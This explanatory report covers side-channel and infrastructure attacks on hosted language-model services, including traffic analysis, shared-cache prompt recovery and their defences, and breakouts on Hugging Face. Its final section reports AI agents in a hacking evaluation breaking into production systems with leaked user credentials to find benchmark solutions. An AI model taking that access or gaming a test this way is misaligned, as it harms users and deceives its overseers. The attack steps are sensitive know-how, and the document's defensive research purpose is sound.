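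Predictable text therefore comes out several tokens at a time, and unusual text comes out more slowly. If the server sends the accepted tokens together, a round with more accepted tokens produces a larger packet. If it sends them separately, they arrive in a burst. Either way, an observer can estimate how many tokens the large model accepted in each round, such as 1, 3, 2 and 1, and this sequence depends on the text of the answer.

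Carlini and Nasr used only the timing of the encrypted traffic. On open-source systems, they could tell medical advice from coding help with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only distinguish particular messages or identify the user's language.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) got better results from packet sizes than from timing. They recorded the traffic from 50 known medical questions and then tried to recognise which one a user had asked. With a server more than 1,500 miles away, they identified the right question up to 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and at most 14.4% of the time from timing. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The 77.6% came from a setting that made the model's wording fairly consistent. With more varied wording, accuracy fell to 24%.

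In separate tests on three other speculative decoding methods, the user reworded the questions, and the best accuracy was between 19% and 40%. These tests are more realistic because an eavesdropper rarely knows the exact question in advance. Wei and colleagues also found that making every token the same length does not remove this leak, because an eavesdropper can still tell how many tokens each packet contains.

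One of these methods, REST, drafts text by looking up phrases in a store of earlier documents or conversations. Any draft the large model accepts must come from the store, so an ordinary customer who watches which tokens arrive together can copy the store's contents. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. They recommend keeping private data out of such stores.

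### The Whisper Leak experiment

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) investigated whether encrypted traffic could reveal that a chat was about one sensitive subject, even when the service hid exact token lengths by sending several tokens together. They did not try to recover the text of the answers.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the subject to detect. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models on 11 companies' services. For comparison, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random so that the service would not answer a repeated question from a cache, which would have changed the timing.

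For each model, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes and times. The first, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The second was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step. The third was a small language model of the BERT type, adapted to process sizes and times as if they were words. The researchers held back 20 of the 100 versions from training for use in testing.

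Recall is the share of target chats that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two into a score called the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scored about 50% here. Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%.

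The table gives the best classifier's results for some of the models. The precision figures are projections for one target chat among 10,000 others.

| Model and host | Tokens per packet | Score | Precision at 10% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
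| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1 | 93.4% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6 | 91.2% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17.7 | 84.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o mini appears twice with quite different results, so the leak depends on the host as well as the model. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a perfect score and timing alone at most 64%. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, McDonald said the classifier could recognise the subject before the answer had finished, so it was not relying only on the length of the answer.

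The experiment tested a narrower ability than recognising a subject. The 100 versions were mostly the same question in different words, and the model probably gave similar answers. The Quora questions covered subjects such as rainbows and coding courses, so few would have been easily confused with money laundering. Bar Or said on the podcast that questions about money and about laundry machines did not set off the classifier, but that was an informal check. The results don't show how well the classifier would distinguish a money launderer's questions from those of a bank employee studying for a compliance exam.

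### One chat among 10,000

When the target subject is rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an eavesdropper records one target chat and 10,000 others. If the recall is *r* and the false-positive rate (the share of unrelated chats that set off an alarm) is *f*, then:

precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000 × *f*)

With a recall of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the eavesdropper can expect 0.1 true alarms and 0.1 false ones, so half of all alarms are wrong. It is easier to picture 100 such groups, with 100 target chats and a million others. The classifier catches ten of the 100, and the number of false alarms depends on *f*:

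| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The classifier therefore needs a false-positive rate well below 1 in 100,000 before an eavesdropper can trust a single alarm. The Whisper Leak test was too small to measure such a rate. Its precision figures fit a test on about 2,343 unrelated chats, a fifth of the Quora questions. One false alarm in 2,343 chats gives a precision of 2.3% at 10% recall and 10.5% at 50% recall, and both numbers appear repeatedly in the published results. A precision of 100% must then mean only that the classifier raised no false alarms among those chats.

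Even with no false alarms in 2,343 unrelated chats, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 780, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the researchers would need about 300,000 unrelated chats without a false alarm.

McDonald and Bar Or warn that they extrapolated from their test. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) also calls the precision figures projections, but it says that a government agency or internet provider could "reliably identify" people who ask about particular subjects. The evidence doesn't support that claim for a whole population.

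A weak classifier could still help someone decide whom to investigate. At 2.3% precision, about one alarm in 44 is correct, whereas only one chat in 10,001 overall is on the subject. An eavesdropper watching a small group would do much better, because the subject would be more common there. If one in ten chats from a campaign office is about a banned protest, a classifier with 10% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 2,343 would be correct in 96% of its alarms.

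The attack may also improve. When McDonald and Bar Or collected a larger set of 121,111 chats with GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, the classifiers' scores kept rising with the amount of training data. Several chats from one person would give an attacker more evidence, although someone who often asks about banking law might be wrongly flagged each time.

### Attacks since Whisper Leak

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), published shortly before Whisper Leak, describes an attack that tries to recover both the question and the answer, not just the subject. The attacker first uses the same app as the victim and records many chats along with their traffic. Software finds the recorded chats whose traffic most resembles the victim's, and a language model writes a conversation that would fit the victim's packets. The attacker sends the guessed question to the app, compares the new traffic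 with the victim's, and tries again.

This method recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation on medical and legal questions. The medical questions were easier to guess because they followed a set format, asking which disease on a list best matched some symptoms. Free conversation would probably be harder to recover.

In the largest later study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 chats with ten small open models. From the traffic alone, their classifier was 97.7% accurate at identifying which model had answered. It picked the right type of request from six, such as coding or summarising, 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. It was also up to 90.7% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working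 on, and could still detect the task from one agent's traffic.

These results show that the leak is general, but they are little evidence of how well an attacker could find a rare subject. Every chat belonged to one of the listed categories, and the researchers ran the models on their own server, using only ten different prompts for each type of request.

### Padding, batching and decoy packets

Random padding adds a string of random length to each message, so the message's size no longer gives the token's length. Cloudflare puts the string in a field called "p", which the user's software ignores. The extra text is short and adds no noticeable delay. McDonald and Bar Or found that padding lowered the attack's score for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service from 97.5% to 92.9%. Padding doesn't change the timing of the messages, and the random lengths partly average out over a long answer.

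Microsoft says that the remaining risk is no longer practical. This judgement is reasonable for mass surveillance, even with a score of 92.9%, because in the main experiment the same model had a similar score but a precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall. It is less reasonable if someone is watching a small group.

Padding every packet to the same size hides the original sizes completely. When Wei and colleagues padded packets to 1,024 bytes, their attack did no better than random guessing. They estimated that this padding requires 230 times as much data, but that figure includes only the text of the tokens. If each packet also carries 91 bytes of wrapping, as in Cloudflare's example, the whole packet grows about twelvefold. An answer sent in 500 packets would then take up roughly half a megabyte, less than many photographs. The extra data hardly matters to one user with a good connection, but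 the total is large for a company serving millions.

Batching, or sending several tokens in each packet, adds almost no data, but the text appears in larger pieces and slightly later. At 50 tokens a second, batches of ten reach the screen every fifth of a second, which few readers would mind. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulation, batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried. However, the attack's score against GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, for reasons they could not explain. Alibaba's Qwen models were also easy to attack, although they already sent more than four tokens at a time.

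A service can also send decoy packets at random moments between the real ones. The user's text arrives as quickly as before, but the traffic doubles or triples. For GPT-4o mini, decoys reduced the classifier's score from 98.1% to 93.3%. When the classifier used only packet sizes, they cut its score for Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72% but made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Earlier research on recognising websites from encrypted traffic suggests that defences should hide size and timing together. According to *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), attackers used timing to defeat a defence that padded packets to a fixed length, and used sizes and directions to defeat one that added random delays. BuFLO, a stronger design, sends data at a constant rate, which could in theory remove the differences in traffic but more than doubles its volume. On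 the podcast, McDonald recommended combining batching with padding as a compromise with less overhead.

A service can also wait until the answer is complete and send it all at once. This removes the sequence of sizes, but the total size and the waiting time still reveal roughly how long the answer was. Bar Or prefers this when nobody is waiting to read the text, such as when a program labels files in the background.

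### Which companies acted

Weiss and colleagues told the affected companies about the token-length attack in February 2024. Cloudflare added padding to its own AI service and to the gateway its customers use to reach other providers. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid bounties. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to repeated messages over six weeks.

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral chose random padding. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied, but McDonald and Bar Or do not name them. The main Whisper Leak results all predate the fixes.

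Developers can remove some of this protection. According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, part of the documentation for its programming library, padding is on by default, but developers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

An app can also remove the protection without its developer noticing. Zhang and colleagues found that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites padded and batched their answers, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. Apps built on the same companies' models often did neither. If the health app from the first section uses a provider that pads its answers, the padding protects only the link between the provider and the app's server. The server removes the padding and may send the text to the woman's phone one token at a time.

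In tests on GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues picked the right medical topic out of ten 73% of the time from the traffic of OpenAI's programming interface, which at the time sent about two tokens per packet. They were right 92% of the time when they used the traffic of a chatbot built on that interface. A developer who wants to protect users therefore has to add padding and batching to the app's own connection as well.

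### Who could carry out the attack

The eavesdropper needs to see the traffic between the user and the service, or between the app and its AI provider. An internet provider can see this traffic for all its customers, and a government may be able to make it hand over the records. McDonald said on the podcast that the attack would also work "in principle" on the Wi-Fi in a hotel or coffee shop. The operator of a small network sees far fewer chats than an internet provider but may know who is in the room.

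A small team could train the classifier. Collecting the data for one model took about a week on a rented virtual machine. The attacker has to collect new data for every model, because each produces different traffic, and probably again when a service changes how it sends its answers. The podcast's host described the attack as the work of states. That seems right for monitoring a country, since few others can see so much traffic, but a private investigator could manage the computing.

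Bar Or pointed out that an eavesdropper can record traffic now and analyse it later. However, the attacker needs sample traffic from the same model, and companies eventually withdraw old models. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone has used Whisper Leak against real users. But such an attack might have gone unnoticed, because recording packets leaves no trace on the user's device or the provider's servers.

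Microsoft advises people to avoid highly sensitive subjects on networks they don't trust, to choose providers that have added protection, and to turn off streaming where they can. It also suggests a virtual private network (VPN), which carries all of a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another company. This makes it harder for the Wi-Fi owner to tell which service the user is contacting, but the VPN company can then record the packets. Carlini and Nasr note that researchers have used traffic patterns to recognise websites through VPNs, so a VPN doesn't remove the leak.

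## Recovering another customer's prompt from a shared cache

Some AI services store work from one customer's request and reuse it to speed up requests from others. An attacker may therefore need only an ordinary account on the same service to recover another customer's prompt, whereas an eavesdropper on encrypted traffic needs access to the victim's connection. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attack called PromptPeek can exploit this sharing to reveal a prompt one token at a time.

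### Why requests share stored work

When a language model reads a prompt, each layer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. To process a token, the model compares its query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the results set how much each earlier value contributes. Earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the server keeps them in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them for every new token.

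A token's key and value depend on all the text before it, so the two "do"s in "How do you do?" have different cache entries. But two prompts that begin with the same text have identical entries up to the first difference. If one customer asks "How do I install Windows?" and another asks "How do I install Linux?", the server can reuse the entries for "How do I install".

Sharing a cache saves a lot of computing and memory. Wu and colleagues estimate that the cache takes up roughly a megabyte per token, and an app that starts every prompt with the same long instructions may have thousands of customers. OpenAI turns caching on by default and discounts reused input by up to 95%.

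The attacker cannot read the stored entries, but can tell from the speed or order of the answers whether a guess matched them. A server that finds the start of a prompt in its cache skips that part of the work, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. SGLang, a free program for running models, also moves the waiting requests with the longest cached beginnings to the front of the queue. One extra matching token is enough to move a request forward, and PromptPeek relies on this.

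### PromptPeek step by step

Suppose the victim's prompt starts "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already worked out "Imagine you are".

1. The attacker has a model on their own computer suggest likely next words, such as "a", "an" and "the". This model must cut text into tokens the same way as the target. That is easy to arrange, because AI companies publish their token lists.
2. The attacker also picks a very unlikely next token, such as "%", for use in dummy requests.
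3. The attacker sends a batch of dummies, then the guesses, then more dummies, and asks for only one token of output each time. The first dummies keep the server busy, so everything after them has to queue. They also put "Imagine you are %" into the cache.
4. The server sorts the queue. The waiting dummies match four cached tokens. So does "Imagine you are an", because the victim's prompt is in the cache too. The wrong guesses match only three tokens and go to the back.
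5. If a guess comes back among the dummies, the attacker adds its last word to the known text and starts again. If every guess comes back after the dummies, the attacker tries other words.

Without the dummies, the attacker could not tell a correct guess from one that happened to arrive first. The attacker also has to notice when the server deletes the victim's prompt to free memory. SGLang deletes the least recently used entries first, so the attacker checks by resending an old wrong guess. If that guess is no longer in the cache, the victim's prompt, which is older, has probably been deleted too.

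Guessing one token at a time makes the search manageable. For a 40-token prompt, an attacker with a list of 50 candidates for each token needs at most 50 × 40 = 2,000 guesses, and about half that on average, if the right token is always on the list. An attacker who could only test the whole prompt at once might face 50⁴⁰ combinations, or about 9 × 10⁶⁷.

In practice the right token is sometimes missing from the attacker's list, and a single missing token stops the attack. If the list contains the right token 99% of the time, the chance of recovering all 40 tokens is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. At 95%, it is 13%. The attacker can try a longer list, but that can take many more guesses. Wu and colleagues recovered more than 90% of tokens in fewer than ten guesses each, but "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093.

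### How many prompts it recovered

Wu and colleagues attacked their own SGLang server running Meta's Llama 2 13B. They used 180 fill-in-the-blank templates from a prompt marketplace, 153 prompts that give the model a role, and 1,000 single instructions. The table shows the share of prompts that the attack recovered in full.

| What the attacker knew beforehand | Fill-in templates | Role prompts | Single instructions |
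|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 78% | 90% |
| The template, but not what the user typed into it | 94% | 99% | 99.7% |
| The user's text and the model's answer, but not the template | Just over half | 98% | 99.5% |

The paper's headline success rates for the three rows are higher (95%, 99% and 98%) because they include partly recovered prompts. One figure is approximate because its published counts add up to 190 prompts instead of 180.

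An attacker who knows the template is the most dangerous, because users of the same app often share a template and only their own entries are secret. In one example, the template asked for a person's gender, age, weight and height, and the attack recovered all four in 60 guesses. The woman with the blood test may be safer than someone who types the results, because if the app puts her photograph before her question, an attacker would have to match the exact image first.

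The average number of guesses per prompt ranged from 948 to 4,843, excluding dummy requests. The real traffic was much heavier, because the server handled up to 16 requests at once and the attack needs more than 16 dummies both before and after each batch of guesses.

The test server also had little traffic. In a separate experiment, the attack recovered nearly whole prompts when there were up to about 200 simulated customers, who together sent less than one request a second. With more customers, the memory filled up and the server deleted prompts before the attack could finish. A commercial service is far busier, but it may keep old entries longer by moving them to ordinary memory or disk.

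### Obstacles on a commercial service

Many services don't reveal the order of the queue, so the attacker has to rely on timing. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sooner the first token arrives when the beginning of a prompt is already cached. The time saved grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrank on faster chips. On a heavily loaded server, queuing delays hid it almost completely.

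Network delays add more noise, and one extra matching token saves very little time. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, could not reliably detect a single extra token on real services. Averaging repeated measurements would normally reduce the noise, but the first attempt caches the guess, so a fast response to the second may show only that the attacker has sent it before. Large services also spread requests over many machines, so a guess may reach one that never held the victim's prompt.

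The attack has to finish before the cache entry expires. Longer storage saves customers money, but it also gives an attacker more time. Making 2,000 guesses in five minutes takes almost seven a second, which a rate limit could easily prevent. If the entry lasts 24 hours, one guess every 43 seconds is enough. *Prompt caching returns cached_tokens=0 intermittently*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, complains that 24 hours has become OpenAI's default and the only choice on GPT-5.5.

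Many caches also match text only in blocks. vLLM, another free program for running models, used blocks of 16 tokens in Pennas and colleagues' tests. An attacker who knows none of the tokens in a block must guess all 16 together, with up to 50¹⁶ (about 1.5 × 10²⁷) combinations to try. OpenAI's guide, as quoted by a developer in *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, gives a minimum match of 1,024 tokens, with longer matches in steps of 128. Blocks protect a template much less, because if the only unknown word in a block is the name of a disease, the attacker needs just one guess per disease.

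### Guessing the meaning instead of the words

Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates attacks on both kinds of cache. The attack software learned from public datasets which words tend to occur together, generated likely inputs, and used response times to choose what to try next.

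InputSnatch attacked a medical app with fixed instructions and an ordinary KV cache, and recovered the exact name of the disease 62% of the time but the exact description of the symptoms only 13.5% of the time. Against legal advice services with a semantic cache, it recovered the meaning of 43% to 100% of questions, depending on the area of law.

A semantic cache is easier to hit because the attacker doesn't need to guess the victim's exact wording, but a hit reveals less. It shows that someone asked about, say, contesting a will, but not the names in the prompt. The attacker may still be able to work out who asked if the service has few customers and the attacker knows who they are.

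### The audit of 17 providers

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues checked whether commercial services shared caches between customers. They didn't try to read anyone's prompts. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They collected 250 timings of these second prompts and, for comparison, 250 of completely new random prompts.

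They compared the two sets with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time *t*, it takes the share of responses that arrived within *t* in each set, and it looks for the largest gap:

*D* = the maximum over *t* of [*F*(*t*) for expected cache hits − *F*(*t*) for new prompts]

If nothing is cached, both sets of timings come from the same distribution and *D* should be small. Gu and colleagues required a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, a gap of about 30 percentage points meets that threshold.

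The researchers detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared a cache across all customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, this applied to a model that turns text into numbers for search, not to the chat model tested. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared cache entries only within one organisation, as both companies' documents said.

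Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. Some stopped sharing caches between organisations or corrected their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the problem before the paper came out. A negative result in this audit is weaker evidence than a positive one. The timing test did not detect DeepSeek's cache, for example, even though DeepSeek was open about having one.

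Providers now generally describe narrower sharing. The table follows Pennas and colleagues' survey.

| Service | Who shares a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation |
| Anthropic | One workspace, a subdivision of an organisation |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account or organisation |
| Google Vertex AI | One project |
| vLLM, with its default settings | Everyone who uses the server |

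According to Google Cloud's *prompt caching* page, other projects cannot use a project's caches for Claude models. These rules protect a company's prompts from other companies, but not from its own staff. A firm that wants to keep its lawyers' prompts from its sales staff has to put the two groups in separate organisations or workspaces.

### Routers that merge their customers

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *KeyPooling* that routers often undo the separation between customers by sending many customers' requests through one account with the provider. The provider cannot tell these customers apart, so it treats them as a single organisation and lets them share a cache.

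Sun and colleagues tested for cache sharing using token counts instead of timing. For billing, many services report how many input tokens came from the cache, and routers pass this number on. They sent four requests from two accounts, called Alice and Bob. Alice sent a long random text, Bob sent the same text, Alice repeated it, and Bob sent something unrelated. If the first and last requests reuse no tokens and the middle two reuse the same number, Bob has read from a cache entry that Alice created.

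Researchers tested five open-source routers, including LiteLLM, with two customers sharing one provider account. All five let one customer detect the other's text, with both OpenAI and Anthropic models, and none gives each customer a separate provider account by default. On OpenRouter, the researchers examined 28 heavily used models and found cache sharing between accounts on 12, which carried about a third of the traffic to the 28. One model showed no sharing on the route they tried, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested. On one route, sharing occurred in all five trials with OpenRouter's own accounts and in none of five when the customers supplied their own provider keys.

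This usually lets an attacker check whether another customer has sent a text the attacker already has. For example, a company's competitor could check whether a leaked set of instructions is in use, but wouldn't learn which customer sent it. On one route to a Grok model, Sun and colleagues also recovered all eight words of an unknown secret, with four possibilities for each word. Their own guesses created cache entries too, so to tell these from the victim's, they sent matching guesses after an opening text the victim had never used and compared the counts.

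That experiment used 258 requests, including the controls. With 2,048 possibilities for each word, the same method would need 98,370 requests. Two attempts with eight possibilities stopped early because a request missed the cache. Reading a stranger's free text through a router is therefore still difficult, but the obstacles are mostly unintended effects of routing and billing, which a provider could remove without thinking about security.

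A router can't easily fix this by opening more accounts. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a router with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace. Routers need providers to offer a practical way to keep thousands of customers' caches separate.

### Separate caches and salts

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected this to lose little of the cache's benefit, since different customers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Coding agents have made such overlap more common, because an agent can begin different customers' prompts with the same long instructions. Sun and colleagues collected 17 sets of public instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens.

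Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured how much separate caches delay the first token of a response. Customers waited 2% to 9% longer with a 13-billion-parameter model and 8% to 39% longer with a 70-billion-parameter model. In conversations with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the wait more than doubled.

A salt does the same job inside a single cache. The server mixes this extra value into each stored block's label, so requests with different salts never match. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), vLLM has offered this since version 0.9. Pennas and colleagues say that vLLM's developers added the feature, which remains optional, after someone reported the timing leak as a security flaw, CVE-2025-46570.

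Using one salt per customer should slow the service about as much as using separate caches. The server has to choose the salt, since an attacker who can set it could copy the victim's. In Sun and colleagues' tests, one of LiteLLM's interfaces dropped a similar field, which put customers back in the same cache.

Sun and colleagues propose sharing only the cached public instructions at the start of a prompt and separating customers' caches before the first private word. In a simulation with 5,713 requests, this raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5% compared with full sharing, while complete separation more than doubled them. The protection depends on the operator marking the boundary correctly, which is straightforward for fixed instructions but riskier if the app inserts a customer's name into them.

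Providers could also delay cached responses so that they take as long as uncached ones. Customers would lose the faster answers, though the provider would still save computation. A delay would not help where the service reports the number of cached tokens.

### Sharing only what seems safe

Chu and colleagues' own system, SafeKV, tries to recognise private text and shares the rest. It keeps every new entry private at first. It then uses simple rules to detect items such as phone numbers, a small language model to check what the rules let through, and the main model to check uncertain cases. In long conversations, SafeKV added 34% to the wait with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 118% for separate caches. With a large Qwen model, it added 12%, compared with 50%.

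SafeKV's protection depends directly on recognising sensitive text. Chu and colleagues express the chance of sharing a private entry as a product:

P(leak) = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃

Here *a*₁ is the share of private entries that the rules miss, *a*₂ is the share of those that the small model misses, and *a*₃ is the share of what remains that the main model misses. Suppose the rules miss 60% and the small model misses half of those, which is plausible because its accuracy fell to about 50% on long prompts whose context mattered. The main model checks only the cases where the small model has low confidence. If it checked everything left and missed 10%, the leak would be 3%. If the small model makes all its errors with high confidence, the main model checks none of them, so *a*₃ is 1 and the leak is 30%.

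SafeKV also has a monitor to catch mistakes. It divides the number of customers who used an entry by the entry's total number of uses, and makes the entry private if the ratio looks suspicious. The paper describes the trigger as a rise in the ratio in one place and a fall in another. An attacker who repeats a guess from one account pushes the ratio down, and one with many accounts can push it up, so either rule alone would miss one of these attackers. In Chu and colleagues' test, the monitor reduced the attacker's success rate to chance, but only after some probes had succeeded.

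CacheSolidarity, a system built by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who created each cache entry rather than examining the meaning of the text. When a second customer reuses an entry, the system flags it. From then on, only the customer who created the entries that follow it can reuse them. Many customers can still share the same opening instructions, but an attacker gets only one guess at what comes next. Waiting times stayed within 5% to 10% of those with full sharing.

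That one guess can succeed. When Pennas and colleagues had a language model guess the private words in real prompts, its first guess was right in 3.2% of them on average. Another 0.6% had a secret in the first block, where there is no earlier entry to flag. Someone who already suspects a particular diagnosis would do better than a model guessing blindly, since confirming the suspicion takes only one try.

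CacheSolidarity can also switch its protection off when the server is so busy that response times don't reveal cache hits. This would be a mistake on a service that reports the number of cached tokens, because that number stays accurate under any load.

| Defence | Speed or cost compared with full sharing | What can still leak between customers | Depends on recognising private text |
|---|---|---|---|
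| Separate caches | 2% to 39% longer wait in the first tests; 118% in long chats with DeepSeek-R1 | Nothing through the cache | No |
| One salt per customer | About the same as separate caches | Nothing, if the server sets the salt and no software drops it | No |
| SafeKV | 12% and 34% longer wait in long chats with two large models | 3.1% of prompts | Yes |
| CacheSolidarity | Within 5% to 10% | 3.9% of prompts | No |

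The last two leakage figures come from Pennas and colleagues, who rebuilt SafeKV from its description because its code isn't public. The rates are close, but the two systems leaked different kinds of text. SafeKV missed sentences such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which contains no name or number but reveals an illness. CacheSolidarity protected those sentences but leaked details that were easy to guess. For medical or legal work, where 3% is too much, Pennas and colleagues themselves recommend complete separation.

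A customer can get most of that protection without waiting for the provider. The health app's maker can supply its own provider key to the router, or buy directly from the model company. If other customers still share its cache, the maker can start every prompt with a long random string, different for each user, so that nobody else's text matches. Sun and colleagues tested a similar marker of about 20 tokens. It had no visible effect on a commercial model in a small trial, but in tests on local models the score fell from 100 out of 100 to 85 with one version and 79 with another. The maker should therefore check the app's answers before relying on such a string.

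## Breaking out of one customer's model into the hosting platform

An attack on a shared cache recovers another customer's text one guess at a time, but someone who can run code on the provider's machines may be able to read it directly, along with any models and passwords stored nearby. Most AI services accept only text and attached files from customers, but a model host also accepts whole models and applications, so it regularly runs software written by strangers.

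Hugging Face is the best-known host of this kind. Developers use it to publish models and datasets, store private ones, and run models on the company's hardware. In 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz uploaded a model that let them take control of a Hugging Face server and gave them a path towards other customers' data. In July 2026, AI agents got in through an uploaded dataset and went considerably further.

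### Why a model file can contain a program

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, which can't do anything by themselves, but some file formats for saving models can also hold code. Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. An instruction can call a Python function with whatever arguments the file supplies. Programmers need this to restore complicated objects, but the function can also be one that starts another program. The code runs while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

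Python's documentation warns programmers about this. But PyTorch, a popular library for building models, used pickle for its files, and Wiz found that pickle was one of the two most prominent formats on Hugging Face. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled the ones that looked dangerous, but still let users run them on its servers.

Criminals have used such files against people who download models. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control the computer. Wiz wanted to know what would happen if the host itself loaded a malicious file.

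### From one model to the cluster

The researchers modified a copy of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, so that a server loading the file would connect to them and run the commands they typed. They uploaded it as a private model and sent it a question through the Inference API, Hugging Face's service for trying out models. The server loaded the file, giving them control. They then built a version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command when a question contained a keyword they had chosen.

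The model ran in a container, an isolated environment containing the files a program needs. Hugging Face managed its containers with Kubernetes, software that groups them into units called pods and spreads the pods over many machines, called nodes. So far, the researchers controlled only their own pod.

The researchers got further through the metadata service, an internal address that Amazon's cloud provides on every machine. A program can use it to look up the machine's identity and get temporary credentials. Hugging Face's pods could reach this service, so the researchers obtained the node's credentials. To turn these into a Kubernetes token, they also needed the cluster's name. They guessed wrong a few times, then found it in a label they could read with the credentials. With the token, they could list every pod in the cluster and read secrets, the passwords and keys that Kubernetes stores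 for the programs it runs.

Wiz's main report says the researchers could have reached other customers' models, while a shorter Wiz entry says they did. The main report only describes them reading secrets and showing that an attacker could use these to move through the cluster, so its more cautious claim seems safer.

The researchers found a separate weakness in Spaces, which hosts customers' applications. Each customer supplies a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for building a container. Commands in the finished application ran under tight restrictions, so the researchers ran theirs during the build instead. The build machine could connect to an internal registry that stored finished containers, including those of other customers, and could read or overwrite any container there. If the maker of the health app had used Spaces, an attacker could have replaced the app with a copy that forwarded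 every blood test.

Wiz recommended requiring a login for the registry and limiting how far replies from the metadata service can travel. A reply limited to one network link reaches the node but expires before reaching a container. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the attack and had more strictly separated the areas where models run. It had also started using Wiz's monitoring products, so Wiz was not an independent judge of the repairs.

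### The dataset that let the agents in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. The company did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had broken in during a test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off. The models were looking for the solutions to the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym.

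Hugging Face uses programs called workers to open uploaded datasets so that people can preview the first rows. The agents needed an account to upload a dataset, and on 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 users in a public dataset. The next day, an agent uploaded a file in HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file can refer to another file that holds some of its data. This one referred to a file on the worker that contained the worker's settings and passwords. The worker opened that file and returned the contents as if they were rows of the dataset.

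Hugging Face checked the web addresses that datasets loaded data from, but not the files they loaded from the worker itself, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian company noze.

The agents then found a way to run commands. The workers used Jinja2, which fills in blanks in text and can evaluate short expressions, to process settings that came with the dataset. The workers didn't limit what an expression could do, so an agent put a command in the settings.

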